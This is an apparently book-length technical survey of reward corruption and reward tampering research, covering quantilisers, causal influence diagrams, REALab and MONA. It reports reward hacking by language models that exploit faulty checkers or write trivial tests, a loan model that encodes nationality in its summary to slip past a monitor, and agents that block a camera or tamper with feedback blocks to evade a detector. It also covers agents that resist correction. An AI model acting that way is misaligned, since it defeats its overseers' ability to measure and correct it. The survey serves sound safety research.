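When extra evidence is unavailable or impractical to obtain, an agent can limit the damage by not always choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, had proposed such an agent, the quantiliser, for cases where a utility function leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash.

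In the 2017 version, the agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Suppose all states are risky and at most $q$ are corrupt. If $k$ states meet the threshold, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $q/k$. In the worst case, a corrupt state has a true reward of 0, while any other state that meets the threshold has a true reward of at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta(1-q/k)$.

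Because high rewards are common, the pool has at least $(1-\delta)n$ members, and the average regret is at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right).$$

(The assumption concerns true rewards, whereas the agent selects by observed reward. A corrupt state could therefore hide a high true reward and make the pool smaller. But this leaves one fewer corrupt state that could show a falsely high reward, and the bound still holds.)

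A higher $\delta$ demands more reward from the honest states but shrinks the pool, which makes a corrupt choice more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/n}$, and substituting this into the bound gives

$$\text{average regret}\le 1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.032$ and the bound is $1-0.968^2\approx0.06$. The two Bayesian agents can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

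| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold $\delta$ | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. It would not help if corruption were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compared this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first prevents an unlucky or maliciously chosen ordering from slowing it down.

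Ordinary ways of adding randomness to a learning algorithm don't give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest observed reward and sometimes takes a random one will almost always end up in the corrupt state. The quantiliser picks the uncorrupted state half the time because it chooses between the two states rather than among the 100 actions.

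In most environments, an agent can't collect a high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues defined a general quantiliser that chooses among policies. It picks policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, because thousands of high-scoring policies might draw their reward from the same corrupt state, which would make a uniform choice among them unsafe. It also favours policies whose reward is spread over more states. Its guarantee is often weak, since a moving agent spends only a small part of its time in any one state. The quantiliser would also have to evaluate every possible policy, and the paper presents it for theoretical purposes only.

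### The gridworld experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser in Aslanides's AIXIjs, on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run.

The experiments compared the quantiliser with two versions of Q-learning. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other, softmax, chose actions with probabilities that increased with their estimated values. The table shows the average true reward per step. Its last column gives the average that a quantiliser would get if it followed the definition exactly.

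| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | Expected from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser observed about as much reward as Q-learning but received far more true reward.

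The result for a single goal tile is much weaker. The formula for the best threshold gives $\delta=0.8$ on this grid, and at that setting the quantiliser earned only 0.049, barely more than softmax. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the grid doesn't satisfy its assumption that high rewards are common. But that doesn't explain why the results varied with the threshold. Empty tiles show a reward of 0.1 and the others at least 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles and should give the same average, 0.45. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Presumably the program departed from the definition in some way that mattered most when there was only one goal.

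The results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.45 when there were two or four goals. A quantiliser makes its random choice once and then keeps to it, so with two goal tiles, about a third of the agents should settle on the corrupt tile and earn nothing. The average doesn't show this, and would be a poor guide if the corrupt state were dangerous instead of merely worthless.

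### When corruption is widespread or hard to count

The quantiliser's guarantee depends on corrupt states being rare compared with good ones. This seems reasonable for the boat, because there are many ways to win a race and an agent willing to give up about 20% of its observed score could choose among them. Everitt and colleagues suggested that wireheading might be rare too, because overriding a sensor could take a long, deliberate sequence of actions.

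By contrast, an agent that already controls its sensor can combine a false reading with almost any state of the world. In the toy experiment on value reinforcement learning, only five of the 20 states had an accurate sensor. If the other 15 were all corrupt, the bound would be 0.98, which guarantees very little. The share of corrupt states also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Splitting the shower into a hundred positions would make the robot a hundred times as likely to pick one of them, relative to any other single state.

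The paper listed several further limits as open questions. In its model, the agent always knows its true state, although a fault that distorts rewards could distort this information too. The corruption function never changes, so the model doesn't cover an agent that makes new states corrupt by building a delusion box. Every proof also relies on a finite number of states that the agent can visit one by one.

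*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that corruption can be detected under a different assumption, that the true reward changes gradually between similar states while corruption produces sudden jumps. The algorithm ranks states by how sharply their observed reward differs from the others and, starting with the worst, marks them as corrupt until no jumps remain. It then replaces each suspicious reward with the lowest value that a smooth reward function would allow.

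They tested it on a grid where the true reward rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. Two corrupt corners showed 11 instead of 6, next to tiles showing 6 and 7. A standard learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detector, the same algorithm earned 64, the best possible, although it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards. It also succeeded when corrupt tiles lay on the way to the goal, a case that the theorem on optimal behaviour doesn't cover.

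The designer has to say in advance which states are similar, and the method depends heavily on getting this right. The method would miss a fault that inflated the reward smoothly over a wide area. It would also reject a real discovery, such as a single state much better than everything around it.

Much of the mathematical work on corrupted rewards measures corruption over time instead of counting corrupt states. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) takes the largest error in any state at each step, adds these up over the course of learning, and treats the total as a corruption budget. This measure suits an attacker who can interfere only occasionally. A sensor that always fails in the shower adds to the total at every step, even when the robot is elsewhere, so the total grows for as long as learning continues. *Corruption-Tolerant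 Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of observations is corrupt, and proves that an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is unavoidable. Like the 2017 argument, the proof uses two worlds that have different true rewards but look the same to the learner because of the corruption.

### Faulty checkers in language-model training

Developers now often train language models with automatic rewards. A program compares the model's answer with an answer key, or tests its code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. These checkers make mistakes, and recent studies of the effects of those mistakes support the distinction Everitt and colleagues drew between noise and corruption.

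Random mistakes in rewards do little harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by the number $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In the theory, the speed of learning is proportional to $J$, and learning goes in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives a similar result for rewards that flip at random with probability $p$. The average training signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2p$ and keeps its direction if $p$ is below one half, though only for this kind of error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

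The outcome is very different when a model can learn to trigger the mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, because the model could start with that word and still do the arithmetic. A checker that wrongly rejected a certain format only delayed learning, since the model learned to avoid that format.

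Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. This fits the 2017 theory, in which two corrupt states among a thousand can ruin an agent that is free to look for the highest reward. Gupta and Joshi make the same connection and suggest starting from the theory of corrupted rewards to develop a theory of exploitable checkers, which doesn't yet exist. An important difference is that the agents in the 2017 proofs visit every state, whereas a language model may never produce the trigger. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, some models exploited a faulty checker and others of similar size didn't.

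Researchers have also tried relatives of quantilisation on trained models. In a method called best-of-$N$, a language model writes $N$ answers and a scoring program picks the one it scores highest. As $N$ grows, the program is more likely to pick an answer it overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, increasing $N$ eventually lowers the true quality of the chosen answer. It also reports that tuning how hard the method optimises gives significantly better results than standard best-of-$N$.

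The gains can be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer selection method on models that control robots, choosing randomly among 75 candidate actions with a preference for high scores. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for every measure and type of error. Because this method draws from individual candidates, it has the same weakness as the agent with 99 actions leading to the same corrupt state. If most of the high-scoring candidates share a flaw, a random draw will probably select one that has it.

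*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers that look unusual, instead of choosing at random. In a simplified mathematical model, the remaining error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $N$, so the method beats best-of-$N$ once $N$ is large enough, as long as the true quality of its chosen answers keeps rising with $N$. Like the spiky-corruption detector, the method treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign, so it also marks down answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

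## Reward tampering and causal diagrams

The theory of corrupted rewards does not distinguish between a sensor that breaks by accident and one that the agent has sabotaged. To remove the motive for sabotage, a designer also needs to know how the agent's actions can affect its reward. Everitt addressed this question in his 2018 thesis and in a technical report he wrote with Hutter that year. In a later forum comment, Everitt said the aim was to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe or whether safe AGI would need a rather different framework.

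### From a catalogue of failures to a graph

The 2018 report sorts failures by where the reward comes from. A programmer may write the reward function in advance, a person may hand out rewards directly, or the agent may learn a reward function from a person while it acts. For each setting, Everitt and Hutter drew a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and listed failures and tools for preventing them. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested sorting the kinds of wireheading, and Pedro Ortega helped with the graphs.

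They also turned misalignment into a number. Let $\tilde u$ be the agent's utility function and $\dot u$ the designer's expected utility given the same history. The misalignment of an agent that starts with policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot u-\tilde u|\;\big|\;do(\pi_1=\pi)\big],$$

the average gap between the two in the true environment $\mu$. Everitt and Hutter first shift and scale both functions to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, which keeps the result between 0 and 2. If two histories are equally likely and the designer rates them 1 and −1, an agent with the same ratings has a misalignment of 0, and one with reversed ratings has a misalignment of 2. The average covers only what the agent actually does, however, so a bad goal doesn't show up until the agent's behaviour brings out the difference. And a misalignment of 1.3 doesn't tell a designer which part of the system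 to change.

Everitt later replaced the graphs with causal influence diagrams, which also mark the agent's decisions and what it is trying to maximise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019; revised 2021) resulted from this change and superseded the report. Its central observation is that each tampering problem corresponds to a path in a diagram, and each remedy corresponds to a change that removes the path.

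### How a path reveals an incentive

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node: decisions, chance events, and utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. Arrows into a chance event or a utility show what affects it, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

The paper's running example is a small grid where an agent pushes three rocks and one diamond around. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The best it can do is 1 per step, with the diamond inside and the rocks outside. Now suppose that the program computing the reward runs on a computer within the agent's reach. Two tiles in the grid act as switches, and the reward becomes

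$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The diamond switch starts at 1 and the rock switch at −1, and each changes sign when the agent steps on its tile. If all four objects fit in the goal area, an agent that flips the rock switch and pushes them in gets a reward of 4 per step. By the user's original standard, the result is worth $1-3=-2$.

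The agent's first action $A_1$ affects the positions of the objects, $S_2$, and the settings of the switches, $\Theta_2$. Both affect the next reward, $R_2$, so two paths lead from the action to the reward:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

The user wants the agent to earn its reward by moving objects, along the path through $S_2$. The path through $\Theta_2$ is reward tampering.

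In general, an agent can influence a node only if the node lies downstream of one of the agent's decisions, and it has a reason to do so only if the node also lies upstream of a utility. If every path from the node to a utility runs through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the node is to learn more from it. For example, an agent may want to clean a gauge that it reads before acting, but it gains nothing by painting a number on the gauge. Everitt and Hutter therefore speak of a tampering incentive only if some path from the node reaches a utility without passing through the agent's decisions. The positions of the rocks also meet this condition, so the designer still has to say which nodes the agent should leave alone.

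A path in the causal diagram is necessary for an incentive, but not sufficient. For example, the agent would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave the maximum reward in every state.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish three kinds of reward tampering, in which the agent tampers with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it takes in. In reward gaming, the agent instead exploits a badly written reward function without changing it, as the boat in the lagoon did.

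### Tampering with the reward function

The proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now. At step $k$ it plans for the reward $R(S_k;\Theta_1)$ instead of $R(S_k;\Theta_k)$, which removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all their own code. The agent must be able to compute the reward of a state without visiting it, which is usually feasible if the reward function is a program.

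Planning with a model isn't enough by itself to prevent reward tampering. Many agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, so one that has stepped on the rock tile a few times may learn that doing so leads to reward.

Even with the remedy, the switches still affect what the agent will do later. Its next action will follow $\Theta_2$, which leaves the path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

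Everitt and Hutter treat $A_2$ as the choice of a different agent, because it may serve a different goal, so the path counts as a means of control. The realistic agent from the 2016 work on self-modification would take this path into account, and the ignorant agent would not. The 2019 paper calls such agents aware and unaware, respectively.

In the grid, an aware agent walks around the rock tile, because its present reward function gives −2 per step instead of 1 if it fills the goal area with rocks as well. It also has an incentive to stop the user from changing a switch. An unaware agent's model lacks the path, so the agent lets the user change the switches. But it will also walk over the rock tile if that is the shortest way to the diamond, and then start collecting rocks.

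Everitt and Hutter call the unaware agent weakly corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to prevent correction. A strongly corrigible agent would also keep the means of correction in working order and avoid changes that the user might later want to reverse. In their example, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if the agent knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function at that point, it starts the process, because its current function rewards every diamond. A designer could penalize such actions, just as they could penalize stepping on the switches, but Everitt and Hutter leave open whether anyone can specify these penalties reliably in a complex world.

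The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If other parties can read the function and use it to decide whether to make a deal with the agent, the agent may gain by changing the function, even as judged by the current one.

### Tampering with feedback

For most real tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. Developers can instead train one on a person's feedback while the agent acts, so the person can correct the agent when it finds a loophole. But this gives the agent a new path from its action to its reward, through the feedback $D$ and then the learned reward function.

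To add this to the grid, suppose the user's true values for diamonds and for rocks are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know them. It can ask an expert, who reports both correctly, or a fool, who always says 1 for both. A simple reward model treats every report as correct.

If the agent asks the expert, it will push in only what the user wants. The diamond then adds an average of 0.5 per step and the three rocks 1.5, for a total of 2. If it asks the fool, it will push in everything and observe a reward of 4, although the true average is 0. The table shows how each design evaluates this choice, ignoring the time spent walking.

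| Agent | Value of asking the expert | Value of asking the fool | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a simple reward model | 2 | 4 | Asks the fool |
| Current reward function, aware | Prefers no change | Prefers no change | Avoids both |
| Current reward function, unaware | No preference | No preference | Learns from whichever it happens to meet |
| Uninfluenceable | 2 | 0 | Asks the expert |
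| Counterfactual, if the safe policy asks the expert | 2 | 0 | Asks the expert |

The aware agent's tendency to preserve its reward function, which protected it from accidents before, is now a fault. In a version of the grid where the expert and the fool chase the agent, it runs from both. Once either catches it, it runs only from the other.

The unaware agent has no incentive to tamper, but also none to find the expert, so it does well only if it is much more likely to come across good feedback than bad. The reward model also has to be accurate enough at all times to penalize any plan that would take control away from the user.

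Uninfluenceable reward learning treats the feedback $D$ as evidence about the user's true values $\Theta_*$, much as value reinforcement learning treats reward. The agent's reward depends directly on $\Theta_*$, so $D$ no longer affects the reward through a learned function. $D$ can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent wants informative feedback and gains nothing from flattering feedback. Because it knows that the fool always says 1, it learns nothing from hearing it. The agent's beliefs satisfy a version of Armstrong's conservation condition.

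*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) concludes that manipulating an uninfluenceable learning process is completely impossible. Its example of a process that can be manipulated is an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the right password. The algorithm has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

For this protection to work, the designer must supply a correct description of how feedback arises, $P(D\mid\Theta_*,S)$. The agent can't learn it from data because it never sees $\Theta_*$. If the designer mistakenly describes the fool as a second expert, the agent values both at 2 and may ask whichever is nearer. After asking the fool, it is certain that the user wants rocks and diamonds, and it has no reason to ask again. The same difficulty underlies the no-free-lunch theorem, and a better diagram doesn't remove it.

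In the counterfactual design, the agent learns from the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed some safe policy from the start. The agent estimates $\Theta_*$ from what it has seen, simulates the feedback under the safe policy, and trains an ordinary reward model on it. It then acts in the real world to maximise that reward. No action can change what would have happened under a different policy, so the path from action to feedback to reward disappears. If the safe policy is to walk to the expert, the agent goes to the expert to find out what the expert would have said. But if the designer picks a policy that leads to the fool, the simulated feedback is always 1 for both, and the agent fills the goal area with rocks. The agent also still needs the designer's description of how feedback arises and a causal model good enough for counterfactual predictions.

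### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without tampering with the function or its training. Suppose the reward program in the grid counts diamonds in a camera image. An agent that glues a picture of four diamonds over the lens receives a reward of 4 per step without moving anything. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current function also assigns the picture a reward of 4.

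The remedy in the 2019 paper is to compute reward from the agent's belief about the state of the world instead of from its latest observation. This is close to Hibbard's proposal of 2012. Suppose the reward for a belief is the average reward over the states that the agent considers possible. Before it acts, the agent then expects

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R(S)\mid\text{what it will have seen and done}]\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[R(S)],$$

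which depends only on the real state. An agent that knows it has covered the lens doesn't believe in the four diamonds, so the picture earns it nothing.

This removes the direct arrow from observation to reward. An indirect path through the agent's belief remains in the diagram, so the protection depends on the belief being accurate. An agent whose world model could not represent a picture on a lens would still be fooled by one. The agent might also corrupt its own model to produce beliefs that yield high reward. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have it evaluate future beliefs with its present model. The reward function still has to read the agent's internal representation, a practical problem that Hibbard also faced. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the function on that representation directly.

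### What the diagrams leave to judgement

A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), used the same method to compare the leading proposals for safe AGI. A commenter on the forum objected that the diagrams divided systems up in different ways, so comparing them could mean comparing things that were not equivalent. The commenter gave the example of comparing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to imitate a slower but more capable system built from copies of that model.

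Everitt agreed that someone has to choose how much to include in each node, and said most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. He replied that the two proposals themselves differ in kind, because one is a general idea and the other specifies a training method in some detail. He also pointed out that causal influence diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning, and said he had not found one for the information-flow diagrams the commenter preferred.

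The reply answers the complaint about comparison, but a more serious problem remains. A design is judged safe when its diagram lacks an arrow, and a designer can leave an arrow out by mistake. If the diagram of the grid had no node for the switches, the standard agent would appear to have no way to tamper. Even people who agree about the problem may draw it differently. A forum post, *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, compares the diagrams with the approach in *Pitfalls*, where the complete history determines which reward function is correct.

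Another objection concerned counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that learn only from answers no person has seen, so they can't earn a better score by using those answers to influence people. The commenter pointed out that some automated system still has to score the answers, and asked why it should be immune to manipulation and how anyone knows that it measures the right thing. Everitt accepted that the argument holds only under both assumptions. He also conceded that the companion paper should weaken its claim that agents in use appear to optimise the reward function they were trained on. A trained agent may have learned a different objective from the one the diagrams describe.

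### REALab

A DeepMind group that included Everitt built a test for tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes three-dimensional game worlds without a protected reward channel. All feedback reaches the agent through physical objects in the world, usually pairs of blocks whose distance apart along one axis stores a number. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like anything else. Moving one block of a pair corrupts the reading until the next update, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading.

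In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent trained on reward ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them off. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator ignored the blocks. A third agent chose each action for its immediate score, which a supervisor based on how good the action was in the long run. It gathered apples until its route took it next to a block, then picked up the block.

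*REALab* reports this behaviour without giving numbers. Its companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, provides them, and counts an episode as tampering if the stored and observed values ever differ by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
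| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. The approval agents are short-sighted, which removes the paths through later steps, so they don't go looking for blocks. The path from the current action to the current feedback still remains, and they use it when they can. Decoupling removes that path too, by asking for approval of an action chosen independently of the one carried out.

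The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before. During training, it penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. But the agent eventually learned to move between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

The results for decoupled approval come from favourable conditions. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about, so the additions cancel out on average. In the experiments, the approval came from a network trained with access to the true reward, which a human supervisor would not have. Each figure is an average of two training runs, and tampering by the standard agent varied by 20% between runs.

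A learning system's incentives depend on details of its algorithm as well as on its objective, and a causal diagram can't capture those details. In one comparison, the Q-learning version of decoupled approval tampered in 12% of episodes when it corrected for how often it asked about each action, and in 19% when it didn't, although both versions learned from the same feedback. In a simpler case, the uncorrected version converges to tampering.

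### MONA

The short-sighted agents in REALab led towards MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method that DeepMind researchers tested on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a false reward later. Training reinforces each action $a_i$ only for its immediate reward $r^I_i$ plus an approval score $r^A_i$, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

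The theoretical argument uses a causal influence diagram. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from $a_i$ to every later state and reward. Under MONA, the objective for $a_i$ includes no reward after $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so the agent has no incentive to control anything after them. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods wherever they compared language models. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. The reward for the first step depended only on whether the tests were valid and correct. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests and lower on a separate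 set of good tests. The pattern appeared over ten training runs of each method.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and penalties for both methods fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary model still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, which passed the information to its second step. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change didn't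 affect its performance.

The monitor contributed less to this than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting is a grid where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so the second box increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The short-sighted agent didn't block the camera, but agents that planned far enough ahead did. When the approval scores were very noisy, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do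 the task at all, but there was still a planning horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

Approval has to come from a prediction, though. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval score. The hack reappeared because the summary could now influence the copy's decision and therefore the score. In the diagram, this restores a path from the action through its real consequences to the reward.

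The researchers designed these small tasks to make a hack available, so the results show how the method works but not how often it would help. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that checks for the expected test cases and prints the stored answers. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first, but warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, as the one in REALab did.

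### Causal incentives since 2021

Research on the diagrams has become a small field. In the peer-reviewed version of the reward tampering paper, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent pursues as a means to reward. Later work has also studied the mathematics of the diagrams. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), examines when a piece of information can improve an agent's decisions. Carey proved that the information can be useful in many graphs where the strongest existing test can't show that it is useless, which is progress toward a complete test but doesn't provide one.

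A path from decision to utility also identifies only what an agent might use as a means. A robot might knock over a vase on its way to the diamond, but the diagram does not show this risk because the robot has no incentive to break the vase.

*MONA* uses the diagram for a short proof about what training rewards, and relies mainly on experiments for the rest of its argument. Such a diagram can probably do no more than this for the language models of 2025 and 2026, because it shows which behaviour a training method encourages, but a model may also pursue goals that its training didn't directly reward. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a model whose developers have given it a lasting character might carry out multi-step hacks even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

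## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do lasting damage while learning how its environment works. The agents in the 2017 study of corrupted rewards could explore freely only because the study assumed they could always return to where they had been. Leike dropped this assumption in his thesis and asked what an agent can achieve without it.

### Traps

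A trap is a situation with no way to recover lost value. Leike's example is a cliff that a robot can drive off. In an Atari game, an agent that loses goes back to the start and plays again, so it has little reason to be careful. Standard algorithms learn that a state is bad only by visiting it. People avoid many fatal mistakes without having made them, such as crossing a street at the wrong moment. Leike attributes this to reflexes and upbringing.

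The usual guarantees for Markov decision processes depend on being able to go back. A process is ergodic if the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite number of steps on average, whatever policy it follows. It is weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy does this. For ergodic processes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, some algorithms keep regret after $t$ steps below roughly

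$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$, the diameter, is the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. The bound grows only with the square root of $t$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If one of the states is a trap, however, the agent can't get from there to the others. Then $d$ is infinite and the bound allows any amount of regret.

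No algorithm can solve this problem. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. In one possible world, the first button gives a reward of 0 forever and the second a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses the first button has a regret of $m$ over $m$ steps in the first world and 0 in the second. Tossing a coin gives it an expected regret of $m/2$ in both. The two worlds resemble the mirror-image worlds in the no-free-lunch proof, but here the agent sees its true reward at every step, although only after making a choice it cannot undo.

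### The dogmatic prior

An agent that has never experienced a trap has to rely on its prior, and a bad prior can make it expect traps everywhere. For example, an agent might have two levers, the left of which gives a reward of 0.3 per step. The agent assigns probability 1/11 to the right lever giving 1 per step, and 10/11 to a single pull of it ending all reward forever. The expected reward from pulling right is about 0.09 per step, so the agent pulls left. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.3 it receives, so its probabilities stay at 1/11 and 10/11 however many times it pulls.

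*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how to do this to AIXI with any computable policy in place of "always pull left". Let $\pi$ be that policy, $\xi$ the weighted average of environments from an ordinary universal prior, and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. Values here are discounted averages between 0 and 1.

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as $\xi$ for as long as every action agrees with $\pi$. After the first action that differs, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
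2. Form a new mixture, $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives some weight to every environment that $\xi$ covers, so it counts as universal.
3. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their relative weights, which are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.
4. Following $\pi$ is worth $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, the same as under the ordinary prior. Any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in total.

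Whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. Setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives the weights in the lever example. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the agent would stay with a policy worth 0.002 even if another were worth nearly 1. Leike and Hutter called the prior that causes this behavior the dogmatic prior.

The results can be absurd. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns 1/3 per step, whereas guessing at random would earn 1/2. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, because it places no value on the future it would be risking.)

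Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this weakness. Changing its universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the predictor sees the right answer after each guess, whatever it guessed. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Its estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, so the agent with two levers is right that the left one gives a reward of 0.3.

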